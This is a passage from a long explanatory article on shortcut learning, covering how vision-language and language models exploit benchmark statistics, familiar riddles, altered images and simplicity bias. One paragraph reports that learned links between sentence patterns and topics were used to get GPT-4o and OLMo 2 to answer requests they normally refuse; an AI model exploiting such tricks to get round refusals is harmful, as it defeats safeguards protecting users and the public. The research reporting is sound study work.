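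Before training, a model asked how many chairs are in a room it can't see has no strong reason to answer "2". After training on four fifths of the counting questions, it can learn that "2" is usually right and answer over half of the held-out ones correctly. What it already knew about refrigerators counts towards its scores both before and after training, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of that knowledge.

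| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.) Programs generated the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench from templates, which helps explain the large gains. In CV-Bench, for example, books were the closer of two objects in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 that included one.

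MMMU consists of academic questions that require specialist knowledge. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but training Qwen2-7B on some of the questions barely improved its accuracy on the rest. Success on MMMU without images therefore probably comes mostly from knowledge. An ordinary test without images would not have revealed the reason for GPT-4o's success.

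Small gains need caution. The scores above use the probability that the model gives to the right option. If only its top choice counts, the gain on MMMU was 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers selected questions that need the image. Training can also raise scores by teaching a model the expected answer format. The gain is a lower limit, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

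Statistical shortcuts can raise a model's score in a way that looks like better vision. Brown and colleagues report that training the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions that used the VSI-Bench templates but were about other rooms raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Removing the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics lowered the trained model's score from 57.1% to 48.7% with the video and from 44.7% to 32.0% without it. This widened the gap between the two scores, whereas removing the same number of questions at random did not.

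New diagnostic datasets can also allow shortcuts. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tests whether models can tell a sarcastic caption from one that simply doesn't match the picture. A classifier given only the captions was right 99.6% of the time, partly because the sarcastic captions came from social media while language models had written the others. To get around this, the researchers also edited individual captions and checked whether a model's answer changed.

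### Five-legged pumas

As with the hypothesis-only classifiers, success without the image does not show that a model ignores the image when it has one. A more direct test keeps the question the same and changes the image so that the right answer changes.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models on altered images of familiar animals and objects. They used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, which gave 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and checked the results by eye. They also altered logos, flags, chess sets and game boards, for example by giving an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. They then asked the models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

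The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17% on the altered pictures, and only 2% on the altered pictures of animals. The 17% slightly overstates how well the models did because it includes optical illusions, a yes/no task on which they scored 51%. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%.

The question doesn't name the animal, so a model has to use the picture to recognise a puma. It then seems to recall that pumas have four legs instead of counting them. This shortcut also explains the perfect scores on the unaltered pictures, so those scores are not evidence that the models can count legs.

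The models gave the usual number in 76% of their answers, whereas poor counting alone would produce a variety of wrong numbers. They also did badly when they didn't have to count. When asked whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs", or a similar question about another altered object, they were right 25% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the background raised counting accuracy from 17% to 38% and halved the share of answers that matched the usual number. The background may have strengthened the models' bias toward the usual number, but removing it could also have made the legs and stripes easier to detect.

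Prior knowledge can't explain every failure. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The grids were new, but the models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and over half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fitted the pattern.

Newer models do much better on the benchmark:

| Model | Source | Accuracy |
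|---|---|---|
| Average of five models from 2025 | Vo and colleagues | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | *SABRE* | 60% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Zhang and colleagues | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 63% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Zhang and colleagues | 75% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, edited | Zhang and colleagues | 91% |

The Gemini score comes from *SABRE* (2026). The last four scores come from *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which used a set of 128 questions, so the comparison with 2025 is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen's score to 91% by building two aids into the model, a finer view of the image and a procedure for counting, which they had developed partly on other questions from the same benchmark. The improvement still suggests that much of the failure came from how the model processed the images, since it could answer most of the questions with these aids.

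The remaining errors may still follow expectations. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that, on the counting questions in a similar benchmark, GPT-5 answered correctly for about 15% of the altered pictures and gave the usual answer for 84.5%, so it made almost no other mistakes.

### Erasing a lesion from a medical image

Earlier X-ray classifiers had predicted disease from signs of which hospital the image came from. A vision-language model could similarly report a polyp because of the surrounding tissue, or because the question mentions one. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested this on 219 images with lesions, including colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays and brain scans.

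They made two copies of each image. In one, a program filled in the lesion to look like the tissue around it. In the other, the control, the same program filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. A model that uses the lesion should stop reporting it in the first copy and continue to report it in the second. The main measure is

evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images denied − share of control images denied

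where "denied" means that the model said the finding was absent or referred the case to someone else. A model that denies 60% of the erased images and 10% of the controls has a gap of 0.5. One that always reports a lesion has a gap of zero, and so does one that denies every edited image.

Gurram and colleagues tested nine commercial models. The table shows six of them, along with MedScope-4B, a small model that they trained on edited images of this kind:

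| Model | Correct when the lesion was there | Reported an erased lesion | Reported a finding on lesion-free images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 41% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 48% | 17% | 0.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 52% | 23% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 54% | 24% | 0.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 59% | 28% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87% | 62% | 28% | 0.27 |
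| MedScope-4B | 85% | 10% | 8% | 0.76 |

The commercial models are almost equally accurate when the lesion is in the image, but they differ by about 20 points in how often they still report it when it is gone. An ordinary test would not show this difference.

The question alone did not cause these reports. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the images with plain grey, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. This looks very different from the mirages, but these models were also newer, received a grey picture instead of nothing, and had the option of asking for a better image.

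Something in the erased images must therefore have prompted the reports, probably the lesion itself in some cases. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which pictures had been edited, and they still saw the finding in 16. The nine models reported the finding 65% of the time on those 16 images and 43% of the time on the 20 that the specialists judged clear. Imperfect erasing therefore explains only part of the problem, although 20 images is a small sample and only one specialist judged each image.

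Training on edited images apparently taught MedScope-4B to recognise missing lesions mainly in edited images. Gurram and colleagues tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each pair from the same patient, one with a polyp and one without. Its gap on these pairs was only 0.24, the same as before the training. A later version that also trained on unedited images reached 0.61 on similar pairs from a new hospital.

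## Do large language models solve reasoning problems by shortcuts?

A classifier trained on one dataset learns its shortcuts from that dataset, so researchers can find likely ones by counting how often a word appears with each label, as they did with "nobody" in SNLI. This is much harder with a large language model, which learns from an enormous range of text. No ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training text, which may also contain the test and its answers. The suspected shortcuts also differ. A model might recall the answer to a familiar problem, respond to a surface pattern such as the form of a riddle, or give whatever answer is most probable after a question of that kind.

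The usual test is to change a familiar problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) did this with riddles and logic puzzles. It took the idea from the statistician Colin Fraser, who had documented language models failing on slight variations of well-known problems.

Results can depend on whether a model answers immediately or writes out its reasoning first, because writing out the reasoning gives it a chance to detect the change in the problem. Many current models can do either.

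### Riddles with the trick removed

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The traditional explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the next day.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 pairs like this by removing the trick from riddles they found online. Nine models, none in a reasoning mode, answered each of the 60 questions ten times. A hundred people answered six questions each.

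| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on the altered riddles as on the genuine ones, and it scored higher than people on both. The other eight models did much worse on the altered riddles, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the genuine riddles and the worst on the altered ones. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time.

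The researchers tested which riddles the models had memorized by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of recall, because a difference in general ability would have moved both scores in the same direction. However, memorizing a riddle doesn't always lead a model to fail the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but their scores on the altered versions differed by 51 points.

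Some of the altered riddles are ambiguous. The cowboy's horse could still be called Sunday if he leaves on Monday, so Fascendini and colleagues counted that answer as right, along with other valid alternatives. The main result was the same under stricter scoring. The question "How is this possible?" is a harder problem to fix, because it suggests that something needs explaining and so gives a solver reason to look for a trick. However, people saw the same wording and looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

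The comparison with people is still a little unfair because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. Those participants might also have missed the change to Monday because they remembered the horse called Sunday.

### Walk or drive to the car wash?

Another question spread in early 2026: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but people usually walk such a short distance. The suspected shortcut is giving the probable answer for a short trip, rather than a memorised answer.

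*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models favoured "walk" over "drive" when they had to answer immediately. Six models favoured "walk" in all six wordings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B favoured "drive" in all six.

The study also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and, as a control, asked about trips to a coffee shop, where walking is the right answer if the shop is near. A model using the intended solution would prefer driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance, but none of the seven models did. They did take the purpose of the trip into account, since the car wash shifted them towards driving by roughly the same amount at every distance compared with the coffee shop. For most of them, this shift was too small to outweigh a short distance.

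Models can do much better when they write out the goal before answering. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several prompts. The model was never right when given the question alone, but it was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it describe the situation and the task first. Adding facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%.

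Models that reason before answering can still fail to reject a plan that cannot work. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions about plans like this, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station. The questions include numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, rejecting the plan 54.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, rejected it 23.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the plan anyway on 44.0% of the questions.

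These scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on everyday questions, because Wu and colleagues rewrote questions to make the catch harder to notice and kept the ones that a strong reasoning model had failed. They acknowledge that the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses. They also found that models could often supply the missing fact when asked about it separately. For example, models could usually state that a slotted spoon doesn't hold water, but they did not use that fact when the question seemed to be about something else.

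*BrainBench* (2026) compared the same models with and without extended reasoning on commonsense puzzles. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions about what people mean in social situations and by 20 points on two other kinds of question. It lowered scores on several kinds of question, which the paper attributes to models replacing a correct first answer with a wrong one as they reasoned further.

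### Changed numbers and small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used school arithmetic instead. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular public collection, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. A program filled in each template 50 times. A model that had memorised the original problems should do worse on the new versions.

They also made a set of problems that each had an irrelevant sentence or clause added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

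The prompts asked every model to work step by step. OpenAI had also trained the two o1 models to reason at length before answering.

| | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

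By 2024, changing the names and numbers in problems made almost no difference to the accuracy of some of the strongest models, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the solution steps in their training data.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, argue that many of the drops on the new versions could be noise. A score of 85% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about seven points either way. They tested 20 of the original open models again with a statistical model that can be written as

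log-odds of a right answer = *d*<sub>q</sub> + *b* × *new* + *c* × *size*

Here *d*<sub>q</sub> reflects how easy template *q* is, and *new* is 0 for the original problem and 1 for a new version. The last term adjusts for large numbers, where *size* is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem. For Oliver's kiwis, that is log 44 + log 58, or about 3.4. A negative *b* means that a model does worse on new versions even after adjusting for template difficulty and number size.

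Without a term for number size, only eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions. The new versions also tended to have larger numbers, because the designers needed wider ranges to get 50 versions of each problem. Adding the size term made the drop non-significant for four of the eight models. But for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

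Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the point about the size of the numbers, showing that models such as Gemma 2 9B add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. This only partly answers the point, because a sum is easier on its own than within a word problem. In response to earlier critics, they accepted that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but said that extensive significance testing would add little to their main point.

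A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, but this is weak evidence of a real drop because they were all tested on the same 100 originals. If those happened to be a little easier than the new versions, almost every model would score lower on the new ones.

The drops caused by irrelevant statements are much too large to be noise, and Długosz and colleagues did not test them. Some may come from ambiguous wording. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, which gives $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Many people might do the same, because they expect an "if" clause to matter, but the study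 had no human baseline. The kiwi problem is not ambiguous in this way, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

Irrelevant numbers remain a problem for some newer models. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models rejected impossible plans less often when the question contained more numbers.

### Familiar sums under unfamiliar rules

A third design keeps the task but changes its rules, for example by asking for addition in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 10, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 5 leaves 3 and carries 1, and the answer is 63. A model that reproduces memorized base-10 sums would answer 62.

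*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Since addition is about equally difficult in bases 8 and 9, a model that does much worse in base 9 is probably relying on practice with familiar bases. The study also checked that models understood each base by asking which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 18 is followed by 20. If a model gets this wrong, its wrong sums may only mean that it didn't understand the instructions.

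Small reasoning models have had trouble with changed rules too. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. When a problem's rules contradicted familiar facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7B model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3B model. The models' written reasoning tended to revert to the familiar facts.

According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), some reasoning models don't go back over earlier steps enough by default on arithmetic with unusual rules, even though this backtracking improved their answers. On factual questions, backtracking made their answers worse, and they did too much of it.

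Giving a model many attempts at the same problem can help distinguish a consistent error from an occasional one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. Even if two models had the same first-attempt score, one that always gave the base-10 answer would fail all 32 attempts at a base-7 problem that requires carrying, while one that only sometimes forgot to carry would probably succeed at least once.

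### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Language models can also learn links between the grammar of a question and its subject. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If many geography questions in the training data have this pattern, a model might use the pattern as a shortcut and treat any question that has it as geography. In an invented example, the model might answer "Why was Lima painted?" with "Peru".

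In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib (2025) trained OLMo 2 models on artificial data that deliberately paired sentence patterns with topics. This training lowered the models' performance on questions about people, places and other entities. A separate test on part of a public collection of instructions found signs of such links in finished models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which suggests that ordinary training data can cause the problem too.

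The links can also be a security risk. Shaib used them to get GPT-4o and a version of OLMo 2 to answer requests they would normally refuse. All of these models answer without extended reasoning, and none is from 2026, so it is unclear how far the results apply to current reasoning models.

### Right answers from unintended rules

An altered problem reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut gives a wrong answer. Researchers have also asked models to state their rule as well as give an answer, using puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a collection of relatively easy puzzles of this type, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside".

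For the largest recent test, reported in *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open reasoning model they tested, Qwen3.5 27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

This inconsistency might mean that the models had learned rules that work on only some grids, but occasional mistakes in applying the right rule would have a similar effect. A model that had learned the right rule and applied it correctly 95% of the time would get all ten grids right on only about 60% of the puzzles.

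In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to state a rule and produce a grid for each of ConceptARC's 480 test grids. The researchers sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses a different idea from the one the designers had in mind.

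In one puzzle, Claude correctly stated that the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fit the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule, which happened to give the right answer, was to list the least common colours in order of their numbers and take the second, or the only one if there was just one.

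Both unintended rules depend on the puzzles' input format. The standard text version replaces each colour with a digit, which gives the colours a numerical order that has nothing to do with the puzzle.

The table shows results for models with a medium amount of reasoning and access to the programming language Python:

| | Right grids | Right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Wrong grids with the intended rule |
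|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 28% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 19% | 30% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 30% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 39% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 21% | 20% |
| People, images | 73% | 9% | not collected |

(The last two columns are shares of the right and wrong grids. The 9% for people leaves out rules that the researchers could not classify.)

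Given the grids as text, o3 got slightly more of them right than people did, but its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule three times as often as theirs. An unintended rule fits every example the model has seen but is much less likely than the intended one to work on a new grid. The published figures imply that o3 produced the right grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and 55% when it stated an unintended one.

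The comparison with people is incomplete because people saw pictures, so they could not have used the digits, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with text. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that others had used high scores on the text version to argue that models reason with humanlike abstractions. Their results are good evidence against that argument, whatever people would do with digits.

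A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid. In the text version, the rule accurately described the grid in 92–98% of the cases the researchers could check, which makes the rules useful evidence of how a model found its answer, but not proof. The rules also varied between repeated attempts. When each model repeated 48 of the items three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times on only about 55% of them. The overall percentages therefore describe how often a model uses unintended rules, but can't be used to predict which rule it will choose for a given puzzle.

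In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the puzzle grids with symbols such as "!" and "?" without changing the puzzles themselves. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on a harder set. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits when it was trained on ARC puzzles. That is plausible, but grids of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process.

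### Right rules and wrong answers

Accuracy can also understate how well a model reasons. When given images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so a large part of the problem was in reading the image.

Producing the output grid can also be difficult. Puzzles about counting usually need only a small grid, and o3 solved 80% of them when they were given as text, compared with 61% for people. Puzzles about removing stray marks require copying the rest of the grid exactly, and o3 solved 47% of those, compared with 89% for people. Beger and colleagues attribute o3's low score to the complex output. That is probably not the whole explanation, since about half of the models' valid rules for those puzzles were unintended.

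Limits on output length raise a similar problem for reasoning models. Liu and colleagues gave models two unrelated maths problems in one prompt, with a shared limit of 10,240 tokens. The models solved both in a single attempt only 8.2% of the time on average. When the researchers gave the problems one after the other, each problem had its own 10,240-token limit. On the combined prompt, a model that runs out of tokens halfway through the second problem gets the same mark as one that can't solve it.

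Time limits also affected the riddle study, where Fascendini and colleagues switched off reasoning for Qwen3.5 because its responses kept exceeding the provider's limit. If they had left reasoning on and marked the missing answers as wrong, the model would have seemed worse at riddles when it reasoned.

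## Why do networks settle on solutions that people do not expect?

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. The loss does not depend on how the network reaches those answers. If a shortcut gives the right label for nearly all the examples it applies to, as shared words do in MNLI, a network that has learned it can reduce its loss only slightly further by also learning the intended solution.

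This explains why a network might stop at a shortcut, but not why it finds the shortcut first or why it sometimes keeps one that is less accurate than the alternative.

### When is a better rule worth learning?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the argument about loss into a prediction. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description consists of a rule, plus corrections wherever the rule is wrong or unsure:

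total length = length of the rule + *N* × average correction per example

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 bits of correction per training example, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and needs no correction. The colour rule gives the shorter total description up to 3,000 examples, after which the shape rule does.

Marty and colleagues tested whether the loss drives a network's choice of cue. They trained networks on different amounts of data to sort pictures of handwritten digits into those below and above 5. The colour of the digit also predicted the label, but less reliably than its shape. To measure how much a network relied on each cue, they shuffled that cue across the test pictures. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. When colour was less reliable, the switch to shape took less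 data, as expected if the loss drives the choice.

More data did not always help. The pictures also had small watermarks at the edge, which in some experiments predicted the label very well, but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. In those experiments, networks relied most on the digit's shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, and with more data they switched to the watermarks.

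Across all the experiments, the predicted and actual switching points correlated strongly (0.976), but the researchers estimated the length of each rule from how many examples a network needs to learn it. The result therefore shows that networks first use what they learn fastest, but it does not explain why they learn colour faster than shape.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. High availability can make a network rely on a cue more than its predictivity justifies.

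To vary the two independently, they built artificial examples from two hidden numbers, *z*<sub>s</sub> for the shortcut and *z*<sub>c</sub> for the core cue, which stands for the intended one. The sign of each number suggests a label, and the cue's predictivity is the probability that the suggestion is right. The network sees neither number directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = *α*<sub>s</sub>*z*<sub>s</sub>*w*<sub>s</sub> + *α*<sub>c</sub>*z*<sub>c</sub>*w*<sub>c</sub>

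where *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>c</sub> are random directions. Raising *α*<sub>s</sub> amplifies the shortcut, so that it accounts for more of the variation in the input, without making it any more accurate.

The two cues are correlated, so even the best possible classifier may use both. The researchers therefore measured

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

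Reliance here means how closely the answers follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core cue, over a grid of 900 combinations that includes many conflicts. (This is closer to what earlier sections called preference.)

When the shortcut and core cues both had a predictivity of 90%, networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, they were biased towards the shortcut when its predictivity was 85% and it was amplified 64 times as much as the core cue. Deeper networks were more biased, while networks with only linear units, whose output is proportional to their input, had little bias.

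Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their approximation, a nonlinear network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of *α* × *μ*, where *α* is the cue's amplification and *μ* is the distance of each class's average from zero. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a *μ* of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the other. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, which could be tiny at a ratio of 1.24.

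In pictures, making a feature larger can amplify it. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger object even when its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks use them.

On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 used the background more than its predictivity warranted. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the background was more available than the bird. On its own, this would be circular, because they had defined availability as whatever makes a network use a cue more than its predictivity warrants. Their next experiment gave better evidence, because enlarging the birds, removing patches of background and taking away the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background.

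Other recent work supports the idea that networks start with whatever varies most in the input. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) calculates that colour accounted for about 25% of the variation between pictures in a version of the coloured digits where 90% of one class was red and 90% of the other green. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classifying textures used a few low-frequency components (gradual changes across a picture), although the many high-frequency components predicted the label better. The networks could learn the high-frequency components once the low-frequency ones no longer competed with them.

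### Cues that are present before training

Researchers can also measure availability in a network before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, passed pictures through networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier to identify an object's colour, shape or texture from the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to identify, followed by shape and then texture.

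They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these cues predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In AlexNet, shape became harder to read from some layers when colour was also predictive, so training had partly suppressed shape even though it predicted the label perfectly.

Networks trained on ImageNet usually prefer texture to shape, the opposite of the preference in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. Hermann and Lampinen used artificial pictures with large shapes and did not apply random cropping, which is one of the causes of texture bias on ImageNet. The preference therefore seems to depend on the pictures and the training recipe rather than being built into the networks.

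In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained a cue that a network could read with a single weighted sum. The cue in the second half was harder because it required XOR, which checks whether exactly one of two things is true, so no single digit reveals it. The network preferred the easier cue even when it was right only 80% of the time and the harder one was right 90% of the time. But there were only 256 training examples, and if Marty and colleagues are right, more data might have reversed the preference.

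### How extreme is the preference for simple cues?

The tendency to learn simple rules is called simplicity bias, and researchers had mostly valued it as a reason why networks work well on new examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They define a cue as simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes. For example, a single cut between light and dark separates white swans from all bears except polar bears. A rule based on shape would be more accurate but would need a more complicated boundary.

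One well-known test joins two pictures into one image. The first is a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST dataset, and the second is a small photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. Every 0 is paired with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the image. Four standard networks used only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random did not affect their answers, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

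The digits were already perfect predictors, so the networks had no errors left to correct by learning about vehicles. A second test did leave errors to correct. One of its 50 input numbers was a simple cue that was right 95% of the time, and each of the other 49 was a complex cue that was right every time. The networks still relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers removed that cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

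The argument about loss can still explain this result, even though a better rule was available. The networks got 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples right, more than the simple cue alone allows, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions, much as the Waterbirds network fitted all 56 of its waterbirds on land. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, it has little to gain from a better rule.

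Later theoretical work supports this explanation. Earlier studies had relied on partly artificial datasets in which features were easy to define, so Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a simple model, a spurious cue competes with the real one during training and eventually suppresses it.

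Networks may ignore the complex cue less completely than they appear to. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines the digits and vehicles and reports that networks generally do respond to the vehicles when the analysis focuses on a network's highest-ranked components.

Researchers also have no agreed measure of simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists the number of straight pieces in the boundary, low frequency, and how easily a linear classifier can read the cue before training. These measures could rank the same cues differently, so a claim that networks prefer "simple" cues can be tested only if it specifies a measure.

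### Which cue wins when all are perfect?

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on drawings of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation changed together, so each cue predicted the class equally well. One class might contain only small red squares at one angle, and another only medium-sized green ellipses at a different angle. The test set contained every combination of the cues, such as a small green square, so a network's answers showed which cue it had learned.

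All three kinds of network tested, including a transformer, relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Two used colour alone, while the third, a 20-layer ResNet, also used some of the other cues. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied mainly on size.

To estimate how complex each cue was, they looked for the smallest version of the ResNet that could learn it almost perfectly from the training pictures:

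| Cue | Adjustable numbers needed | Order of preference in the ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 |

Their explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones. They cite an earlier result for networks with random weights, which says that the probability of getting a rule *f* is at most roughly

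2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>

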